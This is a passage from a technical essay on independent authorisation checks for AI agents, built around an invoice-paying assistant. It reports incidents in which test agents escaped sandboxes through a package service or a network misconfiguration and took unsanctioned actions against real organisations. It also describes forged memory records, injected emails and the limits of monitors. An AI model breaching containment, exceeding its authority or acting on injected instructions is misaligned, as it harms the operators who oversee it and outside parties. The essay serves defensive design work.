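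Even a gateway that reads every payment order may not have the invoice. Suppose the assistant confuses two approved suppliers with similar names and orders a payment of 3,200 euros to the wrong one. The payee is on the list, the account matches the one on file and the amount is below the limit, so the gateway forwards the order. A hook could catch this mistake if the program gave it the invoice as well as the call, because the supplier on the invoice wouldn't match the one in the call's arguments.

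### The end-to-end argument

The best-known argument for checking at the end of a path comes from the design of computer networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which part of a system should guarantee that a file arrives undamaged when one computer sends it to another. The network can check each packet, but damage can also occur on the first computer's disk, in either computer's memory or while the second computer writes the file to disk. In their solution, the transfer program reads the finished copy back from the second disk, calculates a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) and compares it with the original's. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match.

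That comparison is necessary however reliable the network is, so improving the network makes retries rarer but doesn't make the result more correct. Saltzer and colleagues report that programmers at MIT relied on the intermediate checks instead. The network verified data on every hop between gateways, but not while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million, and over time it corrupted the source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by hand from old printouts.

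A tampered `pay` resembles that gateway, because it changes the data after an earlier check has approved it. Applied to authorisation, the argument for putting the decisive check at the last point before the effect needs five premises:

1. Faults can enter at any step between the grant and the effect, and a check can't catch a fault that enters after it.
2. Every route to the effect passes the last point.
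3. The last point can still refuse.
4. The last point has the information it needs to compare the effect with the grant.
5. The operator controls the last point, or can rely on whoever does.

If all five hold and the last check works correctly, earlier checks don't prevent any additional unauthorised effects. They may still be worth having, because they often use fewer resources and they give the agent an early chance to correct a mistake.

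The premise about later faults is hard to dispute. It applies even within the last check if something can change between the decision and its execution. ZTAC, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, identifies the object an operation will affect before deciding whether to allow it, then verifies at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

Whether every route passes the last point depends on the effect. All transfers from one bank account go through the bank, but payments by company card end somewhere else and need their own check. Disclosures are harder to check, because a supplier's account number can leave in an email, a web request or an uploaded file. Each recipient is a separate last point, and the firm can't put a check at all of them. A check on disclosures therefore has to go at the firm's own network exit, which is the last place these routes share, even though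 it isn't the end of the path.

The last point on the path can't always refuse an action in time, either. PyPI removed the malicious package about an hour after it became public, and by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. If an error in a file transfer is detected late, the file can be sent again, but retrying doesn't undo a payment or a disclosure. A receiving service that cleans up afterwards therefore doesn't satisfy the premise.

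### Which end has the information

The end-to-end argument can also support the opposite conclusion, that the framework hook, which is part of the application, is a better place for a check than the network exit. Saltzer and colleagues wanted designers to move functions out of the network and into the application, because only the application has the knowledge to perform them completely. They also warned that a lower layer might do the job less efficiently because it has less information.

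The disagreement is about which points count as the ends. Saltzer and colleagues say designers must identify them carefully, and they call the end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. In a phone call, they note, the network shouldn't delay speech to repair damaged packets, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. For a payment, the natural ends are the person who gave the grant and the bank that changes its records. The agent's program is between them, like the faulty gateway.

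An agent also differs from the file-transfer program in trust. The program could check its own work because nobody suspected it of damaging the file on purpose, but an agent steered by injected text can't be trusted to do so. Rickard reports in a personal blog post, *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, that Clark returned to the subject in 2000 and recognised that the internet now had users who might not have others' best interests at heart.

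The 1984 paper makes an exception that fits agents better than its main example does. It says an application should encrypt its own messages, but it also allows the network to encrypt all traffic automatically, as an extra barrier in case a misbehaving program deliberately sends out information. Saltzer and colleagues consider the two kinds of encryption complementary and say neither can meet both needs. A check at the network exit is a barrier of this kind, and it can be useful even if it is crude. Deciding whether a particular payment matches a particular invoice requires knowledge of the application.

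The information a gateway needs depends on the grant. With the register and a running total for the day, a gateway can enforce all three of the invoice assistant's conditions without access to the invoices. It forwards the payment to the similarly named supplier because the grant doesn't forbid it, even though the firm didn't intend it. If the firm adds the condition "only against an unpaid invoice from that supplier", the gateway needs the invoices too.

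Connecting the gateway to more of the firm's systems can supply such information, but each connection makes the check larger and harder to verify. Some research systems bring context to lower levels. CSAgent, for example, uses an operating-system service to evaluate policies that depend on the user's intent and on what is happening in the session. Zhou and Zhang point out that this group of systems relies on models of the application or on observations made while it runs. If the service misjudges the user's intent, it will enforce the wrong policy.

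The premise that the operator controls the checkpoint is often the weakest. The firm doesn't run the bank, and the bank's checks protect the bank and its customers in general rather than enforce the conditions attached to one assistant's authority. Anthropic's incidents show how little an operator can rely on the organisation at the other end to notice a problem. Its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of its report, and neither had noticed. The firm should use any limits the bank offers, but it should put the decisive check at the last point that it controls and that all routes share, which for payments is a gateway holding the only credential.

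### A grant that travels with the request

The firm can also give the gateway the missing context by attaching it to the request. Suppose an accountant approves an invoice in the firm's accounting system, which the assistant can't change. The system then writes a narrow grant containing the invoice number, the supplier, the account on file, the amount, an expiry time and a unique serial number. It signs the grant with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and any later change to the grant makes the verification fail. The payment then proceeds as follows:

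1. The assistant attaches the grant to its order and sends both to the gateway.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and the expiry time.
3. It compares the account and amount in the order with those in the grant.
4. It looks up the serial number and refuses the order if another payment has already used it.
5. It adds the bank credential and forwards the order.

The gateway needs neither the email nor the model's context, so it remains small. It rejects any order without a matching grant, whichever program sends it, so a script can make only a payment that the accountant approved. If a tampered `pay` changes the account number, the order no longer matches the grant. The serial number can serve as the idempotency key, if the bank accepts one.

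Several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use parts of this design. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific tool calls. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standard description of one operation. CAPMAS uses tokens that an agent can narrow but not widen when it passes them to another agent along with part of a task. The common industry standards are coarser. The authorisation specification for MCP, for instance, standardises only broad permissions, roughly like those of the bank token that omitted all three of the firm's limits.

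A signature proves that the issuer approved the payment, not that the approval was right. If the assistant fills in the account number and the accountant just clicks "approve", the system will sign a payment to a fraudster's account as readily as one to a supplier's, so the accounting system itself has to take the number from the register. Similar care is needed when software chooses a grant's scope. CAPMAS selects permissions by how closely their meaning matches the task, and Zhou and Zhang note that this kind of selection may depend on a model. Cryptography then prevents the grant from growing, but it can't correct a grant that was too broad from the start.

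Signed grants therefore separate the decision from its enforcement. Something with access to the invoice decides what is permitted, outside the agent and before it acts, and something close to the bank enforces that decision. This works for invoices because the firm knows the payee and the amount in advance. Signed grants are much less suitable for an assistant that answers customers' emails. Nobody can list the permitted replies beforehand, so the grant would have to be broad, and a check at the exit would again have to determine the purpose of each message.

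### OpenAI's package service

In the summer of 2026, two companies reported that agents had left environments the companies believed were sealed. In both cases, the agents were being tested on hacking skill without the safeguards used for released models, so that the results would show what the models could do. Without those safeguards, the network boundary mattered much more than usual.

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, and disabled internet access for some tasks. The agents still needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a third-party package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory had internet access to download packages. In July 2026, agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory to reach the internet through it, and then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

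OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without its own internet connection was offline. But the package service was a second exit, and complete mediation requires a check on every exit. A further check, a gateway on the service's outgoing traffic, could have limited it to the registries it needed, even after the agents had gained control of the service. The gateway would have had to run outside the service so that the agents couldn't change its rules.

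OpenAI responded similarly. In its technical report on the incident, it says it is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and limiting indirect routes through shared services. High-risk workloads now have separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, although two controls can still share a fault. Further measures should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, which applies the tamper-proof requirement to a network.

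Checks nearer the model might also have helped. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI reran the system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

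OpenAI made these findings itself after it knew what to look for, and it says it used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An alert also doesn't block an action by itself. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, and the agents may keep working in the meantime.

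Upstream rules would also have made a large difference. OpenAI found that its production software and system prompt can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100, but it had deliberately left them out. An operator who removes upstream rules to measure a model's abilities depends on the boundary to contain what the model does.

### Anthropic's missing setting

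In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration rather than a vulnerability in the boundary gave the models internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, provided the test environments, and Anthropic had told the models they had no access. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither noticed it until a review that began on 23 July 2026. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

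The statement in the prompt couldn't block a connection. It also misled the models, which treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of each run. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but these tests ran without them.

Another check could have stood at the test environment's network exit. If the exit had blocked every destination not explicitly permitted, a forgotten setting would have left the environment closed. This wouldn't have helped if somebody had permitted the whole internet by mistake, so the setting also needed testing. Anthropic says carefully validating every internet path before the tests is one measure that could have revealed the problem sooner. A simple way to do this would be to have a program inside the environment try to contact an outside server before each run and cancel the run if it gets an answer.

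## What makes a check independent

A check can run outside the agent and still fail whenever the agent does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several safeguards at once. For example, the firm might have a second language model review the invoice assistant's payments. The email about the supplier's new bank account would defeat both safeguards if both models treated it as genuine.

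### Five senses of independence

Independence can mean at least five things, and a check can have one of them without the others.

- Separate privileges and host: the check runs on another machine, or at least under another account, so the agent's program can't alter it or use its credentials. A comparison inside the assistant's own program lacks this, however well someone wrote it.
- Separate information: the check doesn't rely on the agent's account of itself. It looks up the supplier's bank account in the register instead of accepting the agent's statement that the account is on file.
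- Separate mechanism: the check works differently from the agent. A fixed rule that compares two account numbers can't misinterpret an email, because it doesn't process emails. A second language model can.
- Separate control over the policy: the agent can't change what the check permits. A gateway on a well-protected machine lacks this if the assistant may edit the register that the gateway relies on.
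- Separate development: different people wrote the check, ideally from different documents. Suppose one team writes both `pay` and the gateway, and wrongly assumes that the bank's format takes amounts in cents. For an invoice of 3,200 euros, `pay` sends the number 320,000. The gateway interprets this as 3,200 euros, which is under the limit, and the bank transfers 320,000 euros.

AEGIS, the gateway that compares tool calls with a list of suspicious patterns, runs in a separate process and uses a separate mechanism. But it gets its information from code attached to the agent's program, so that information is much less independent.

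### Naming the shared fault

The firm can test for all five senses of independence at once by trying to name a single fault that would both cause an unauthorised payment and make the check allow it. The table applies this test to four designs for the invoice assistant.

| Design | What is separate | A single fault that defeats both |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the same model reads the assistant's conversation and approves each payment | Little, apart from the second model's instructions | The email about the new account convinces both copies |
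| A fixed rule inside the assistant's program compares the account with the register | Mechanism and information | A compromised software package in that program changes the account number and disables the comparison |
| A gateway on its own machine applies the same rule and holds the only bank credential, but the assistant may update the register | Mechanism, privileges and host | The email leads the assistant to enter the new account in the register and then pay it |
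| The same gateway, but only purchasing staff can edit the register, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file | All of the above, plus control over the policy | A member of staff enters a wrong account, or one team misunderstands the bank's format in both programs |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so the test can't show that a design is independent. It can still help compare designs, because some shared faults are much easier to cause than others. A stranger can cause the fault in the first and third designs by sending one email. In the last design, the stranger would also have to deceive a person who phones the real supplier.

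The third design is probably the easiest to build by accident. It has a separate machine, a fixed rule and a protected credential, so a security reviewer who looked only at the gateway would find nothing wrong.

The test also helps distinguish shared faults from gaps in what a check covers. The gateway forwards a payment to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers because it doesn't have the invoice. It hasn't made the assistant's mistake, so separating it further from the assistant wouldn't help.

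A little arithmetic shows why shared faults matter so much. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent orders a bad payment for some reason of its own, $b$ the probability that the check misses it for an unrelated reason, and $c$ the probability of a shared fault that defeats both. The probability that a bad payment goes out is then

$$c + (1-c)\,ab.$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1%. Without shared faults, one payment in 10,000 goes wrong. If $c$ is 0.1%, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Halving the check's own error rate $b$ reduces that only to about 10.5 in 10,000, so the firm would gain far more by finding and removing the shared fault. These numbers are invented, and $c$ is usually the hardest of the three to estimate.

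### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a well-known case of a missing independent check. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987, though only eleven of the machines were in service.

The Therac-20, the model before the Therac-25, had protective circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer. It also had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from running in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to reproduce all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

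The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas, but its interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured. The machine in Tyler lacked those interlocks. By the standards of accident research, this is strong evidence that the interlocks prevented injuries, although the machines differed in other ways and Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause.

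AECL's quality assurance manager had told a customer that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs were developed independently from a common base. He apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 reused some of the Therac-20's routines. People discovered the reuse only after the accidents, when they found a related bug in the Therac-20. That machine's interlocks had protected patients from the error but had also hidden it. A firm with a payment gateway can avoid hiding its assistant's errors by recording every payment the gateway refuses. Otherwise a year without a bad payment may look like evidence that the assistant is reliable, and somebody may propose removing the gateway.

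The machine's ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose, also failed. The intense beam that caused the overdoses saturated them, so they indicated a low dose. This was a common-cause failure even though the sensors were separate hardware, because the same beam injured the patient and disabled the instrument that should have detected the overdose. Leveson and Turner note that nothing independently checked whether the software was operating correctly.

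AECL's 1983 safety analysis didn't reveal any of this because it left out programming errors. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justification.

After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, without needing to identify which bug caused it. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to the 1993 article, quotes a later review in which inspectors found no improper paths in the code for two beam functions. They still couldn't be confident in code that complex, so AECL retrofitted interlocks that didn't depend on the computer.

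A hardware check isn't necessarily independent of software. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A relay that opens only on the main program's command is subject to that program's faults.

### Programs that separate teams write

Having different people write the check might avoid shared mistakes. Software engineers developed this idea into N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny.

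Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers gave them all the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

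Six of the versions never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and all succeeded on more than 99%. Yet on some inputs as many as eight versions failed together. Even if every version had failed on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight independent failures coinciding anywhere in the million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded systems engineers, quotes the researchers as rejecting the model of independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem.

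Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were similar. Ambiguity in the specification can't explain much of the result, because the researchers had corrected the specification after an earlier experiment. In an ordinary project, an ambiguous specification would probably add more shared errors.

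Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed their work. They had tested only whether versions fail independently in the statistical sense. Separate development can still help, because a second version catches any fault in the first that it doesn't share. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. But the result does rule out multiplying the two versions' failure rates to get the failure rate of the pair.

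More testing can't easily fix this. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. An accounts department doesn't need that level of reliability, but it too will rarely see enough joint failures to measure well how often they happen.

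N-version programming was expensive when people wrote every version. Language models have made additional versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. But if one model writes both the payment tool and the gateway, the two programs are less independent than the versions written by Knight and Leveson's students. A firm can't tell from product names whether different companies' models make the same mistakes, so that has to be measured.

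### Control and protection in industrial plants

Chemical plants and similar facilities have long used one system to keep pressure and temperature within their normal range and a second, the safety instrumented system, to shut the process down if they reach a dangerous level. IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems, calls for separation between the two.

According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, the standard's main reason for separating the control system from the safety system is to reduce common-cause and systematic failures, so that a failure of the control system has as little effect as possible on the safety system. A second reason is that engineers can then change, maintain and test the control system freely, and validate the safety system more easily.

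The practical reason may matter even more for agents. The firm might change the assistant's model or prompt every few weeks. If the payment rule is part of the same program, each change could break it, so the firm would have to retest it. A separate gateway can stay the same for a year.

Separation is possible within an integrated system. The 61508 Association notes that such systems are increasingly common, and that their makers achieve separation through measures such as separate processors and diverse hardware or software. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists further measures against common-mode failure (several components failing in the same way): diverse technology such as relief valves, independent utilities, independent maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. Utilities and maintenance are easy to overlook. If the assistant and the gateway use the same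 login service, an attacker who controls that service controls both, and an administrator who updates both with one script can break both.

### Models that call a record forged and act on it

An agent asked to examine its own instructions before acting is the least independent check on itself. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this kind of check on a simulated file-management assistant with a memory for notes and a tool for deleting files. Leong placed a forged record in the memory that claimed the authority to order a deletion. In some runs, Leong also instructed the model to first look for false claims of authority and report its findings.

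Ten models gave 3,000 responses to the forged record with such an instruction, and 509 of those responses went on to delete. Two other models, acting as judges, agreed that 25 of the 509 had also called the record fabricated or untrustworthy. Many of the 25 were repeats, leaving 12 distinct responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the 25, which a third judge read as stating that the record was forged. GPT-4.1 nano produced the other seven, which the third judge read as stating only that nobody could verify the record.

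Models can therefore act on an instruction just after calling it forged, but they rarely do. Seven of the ten models deleted nothing once they were told to look for false claims, although five of those seven had deleted without being told this, GPT-5.4 in all 150 runs and the other four in 15 to 40. The study has a single author, no human checked the judges, and nobody has replicated it independently. Leong has also withdrawn a much larger figure from the paper's first version, because the keyword search that produced it had mostly matched sentences denying that anything was forged.

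The wording of the instruction mattered more. GPT-4.1 mini deleted in 6 of 150 trials with one version and in all 150 with a longer one that ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deleted anything in response to the forged record, but with the same kind of instruction it also raised doubts about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, so stated suspicion was a poor signal of forgery. These results show that the effect of a text safeguard can change when other text in the context changes. They don't measure how often models break an explicit rule, because the system prompt didn't forbid deletion.

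Leong then moved the decision out of the context, using two checks that the model couldn't influence:

1. Before a record enters the context, a program verifies its authentication code, a short tag computed from the record and a secret key. It drops any record whose tag is missing or wrong, and any record that is too old or that someone has already used.
2. Before a deletion runs, a program verifies that a token covers the folder named in the call. The system issues the token before it runs the model and never shows it to the model.

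The test had 1,350 trials with three models. The first check rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records, so no model received them. The second denied all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led outside it through a link, so a check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed them. Leong describes this as a test of whether fixed rules work as written. It doesn't estimate how well they would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

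The checks didn't stop every unwanted deletion. In 42 trials, a properly signed record contained a malicious request to delete something inside the permitted folder, and a valid token was available. The deletion went ahead in 31 of them. The signature proved where the record came from and the token covered the folder, but neither showed whether anyone wanted the files deleted. The firm's signed grants have the same limit. A gateway that verifies them can be separate from the assistant in all five senses and still forward a payment the firm doesn't owe.

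### A completion check without the agent's history

A simpler measure is to withhold the agent's account of itself from the check. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an agent that operates desktop software. When the agent declares a task finished, a separate checker starts with only the original task and access to the machine. It can read files and application data but has no editing tools, and it never receives the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. If the checker rejects the result, the agent gets up to three rounds of corrections.

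In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy of the events was in the downloads folder, but the calendar contained only eight. An agent that had seen the complete copy could easily report success. The checker looked in the calendar and rejected the result.

Over 108 long tasks, removing the checker reduced the share completed perfectly from 26.9% to 23.1%. The checker approved 28 of the 29 perfect results, but it also approved 68 of the 76 flawed ones that reached it. Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the wrong approvals to problems like a missing or misplaced file, which such a checker could have caught. Most of the others involved wrong values, where the agent had misinterpreted something in the source documents and the checker made the same mistake when it read them. The researchers call this a common-mode failure.

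All the runs used Claude Opus 4.8, so the checker had the same way of interpreting the documents as the agent. It also had the same documents, and differed only in not having the agent's account. This may explain much of the difference from the file-copying study by Orzechowski and colleagues, where a separate program confirmed results far more reliably. That program tested a condition that people had set in advance, and it didn't have to interpret the task. The tasks in that study were also much simpler, so the comparison is only suggestive.

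A reviewer for the invoice assistant could likewise receive only the invoice and the register. The assistant's explanation of why a payment is urgent would then no longer influence the reviewer, but the reviewer might still misread a decimal comma the same way the assistant did.

### Legitimate work that an independent check blocks

Suppose an accountant phones the supplier, confirms that it has changed banks, and tells the assistant in the chat to use the new account. The firm now wants the payment to go through, but a gateway that relies only on the register refuses it. Exceptions and corrections like this often exist only in the conversation. A check without access to the conversation will block some legitimate work, and it will block more when users change their minds more often.

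In a separate test, Leong found that attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a defence and never under full enforcement. But full enforcement also blocked every legitimate high-risk request that came from a user or a tool, because it relied only on the source's label. The strict version of Hempel and colleagues' monitor had a milder form of this problem, with the monitored agent completing about half as many tasks as an undefended one.

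If the gateway received the whole conversation, it could find the accountant's instruction, but it would also receive the fraudulent email. It would then need a language model to tell the two apart, and a single email could again defeat both the check and the assistant.

It is better for the check to read the facts it needs from authoritative sources than from the agent. The accountant enters the new account in the register, using a login that the assistant doesn't have, and the gateway finds it there. The evidence suggests that a check isolated from the agent needn't cause many false blocks when such sources exist. Yang and colleagues' checker had no history and still rejected only one of 29 perfect results. In Leong's sandbox, where the owner's approval produced a token in advance, legitimate deletions went ahead in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the other trials failed because of a limit on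 the length of the models' output, and raising it increased the count to 144.

Someone still has to decide which source is authoritative for each fact. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the checker worked out the status of 40 sales leads again from the source material and rejected one status that the agent had taken from an outdated record. The agent corrected it using a newer email, and the checker approved the result. Trusting the newer email was right for sales leads, but a checker that let a newer email override stored bank account details would approve the payment the firm is trying to prevent.

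This approach also takes up people's time. The accountant has to spend perhaps a minute recording the exception as well as mentioning it. That is clearly worthwhile for a change of bank account, which many firms would want recorded anyway. But nobody will keep an authoritative record of every preference for an assistant that rearranges meetings all day based on casual remarks. The firm would probably do better to accept a less independent check for meetings and keep the strict one for money.

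## How a check tells an unauthorised effect from an authorised one

A check with reliable facts about a payment still needs something to compare the payment with. It could use the permissions of the agent's program, since most computer systems already refuse requests from programs without permission. But that comparison can't stop a program from using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

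### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users ran a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

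The permission check worked correctly, since the compiler was allowed to write to that location. The user did not have that permission, but no part of the system compared the request with the user's authority.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added such a file. Tymshare let programs state which of two authorities they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the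 compiler overwrite it.

The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Its bank token authorises transfers from the firm's account. A stranger can't order a transfer, but can email an account number that the assistant puts into an order. The bank finds nothing wrong when it verifies the token. A signed grant for a single invoice works much like a capability, because it both names the account and authorises the payment to it.

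### What an agent can do, may do and needs to do

A check can compare an effect with any of three boundaries, which are usually of different sizes:

- What the agent can do. With the bank token, the assistant can send 50,000 euros to anybody.
- What the agent may do. Under its grant, it may pay approved suppliers, at the account on file, up to 5,000 euros each per day.
- What the task calls for. Today's task is to pay one supplier 3,200 euros for one invoice.

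The payment to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers is inside the grant but outside the task.

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, could do much more than their testers intended. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempt targeted a public software project, whose maintainer refused the agent's change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

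None of the agents escaped from its sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI warns that these few events, which occurred under very specific conditions, don't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

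In an opinion article, *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure like the one at OpenAI, where agents broke through the boundary. A check at AISI's sandbox boundary that tested only whether the agent had internet access would have allowed all 19 actions. AISI meant the access for downloading tools, but no control enforced that purpose. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough either, since a site that offers tools for download may also let visitors post content. The policy would have had to allow reading from such a site but block writing to it.

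A check that looks only for malicious actions can miss prohibited ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examined 66,192 published versions of skills, which are packages of instructions that agents follow. It found 705 that every scanner in the registry had rated clean but that contained instructions to do something two common security standards prohibit, on the authors' reading. Typically, the agent was instructed to download an installation script and run it immediately. A manual check of 100 of the 705 confirmed 92 and found no sign of bad intent in any of them. One publisher accounted for 506 of the 705, so the count is weak evidence of how common the practice is among publishers. Taneja and Weber also have an interest in the result, because they work for Pheo, which makes a gate for agents' commands.

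The scanners weren't wrong about these skills. The same installer may be acceptable at a small start-up and forbidden at a bank, and nothing in the script shows which applies. The operator therefore has to supply the standard, which can take four main forms.

### Fixed rules over arguments and current state

The simplest standard is a rule that the operator writes in advance. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a program that enforces such a rule a gate and define it as a function

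$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

A gate contains no language model and changes nothing. For `pay`, it would compare the supplier, the account and the amount with the grant. If it rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason.

Rules of this kind are well suited to ordinary mistakes, and Reddy and colleagues measured how much they help on the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where an agent changes and cancels bookings for simulated customers. The model has to follow a written airline policy, but the tools don't enforce it, so a well-formed call to cancel a non-refundable booking succeeds. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent wrong states, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error, so an operator reading the record of the run would have found nothing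 unusual.

The researchers then added four gates. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success over 50 tasks with five trials each rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks that succeeded in all five trials rising from 8.0% to 26.0%. In a replication with 15 new trials per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

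If the gates caused the gain, it should be concentrated in the tasks where a gate rejected something. That was true of most of it. Success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a gate fired and by 5.0 points on the other 24, a difference that could be chance. Weighted by the number of tasks, these add up to the overall gain:

$$\tfrac{26}{50}\times 19.2 + \tfrac{24}{50}\times 5.0 \approx 12.4.$$

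Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate by comparing the calls it blocked with a correct solution of the task:

| Gate | What it blocks | Times it fired | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 78% |
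| Baggage | Baggage changes that misprice bags or remove them against the policy | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a booking | 9 | 100% |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the 12-point gain in success rate. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the rate, but removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered the rate by only about 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The evidence on the baggage gate is clearer. It was as deterministic as the cancellation gate but was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, since a deterministic gate applies its rule consistently even when the rule is mistaken.

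The cancellation gate was especially useful when a customer lied, because it looked up the booking and didn't use the customer's story. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 trials, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

But blocking a wrong call doesn't complete the task. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five trials. Gates also added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions. On eight retail tasks with such tools, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 trials without gates and 37 with them. The difference could be due to chance, and a coding error in one gate explained much of the drop.

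GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these percentages don't describe current agents. Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which is newer but also no longer current. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, which fired in 43 of 250 trials, so this model still attempted changes that the policy forbade. Nobody has replicated that result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The researchers wrote the gates with these tasks in mind, then tested them on the same tasks. They didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked, and some of the gain may come from the explanation that an agent receives when a gate rejects its action.

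Their gates also fail open, which is reasonable in a benchmark but not for payments.

A fixed rule can use only what can be worked out from the arguments and the stored records, so the rule for `pay` can't catch the payment to the similarly named supplier.

### Policies derived from the task

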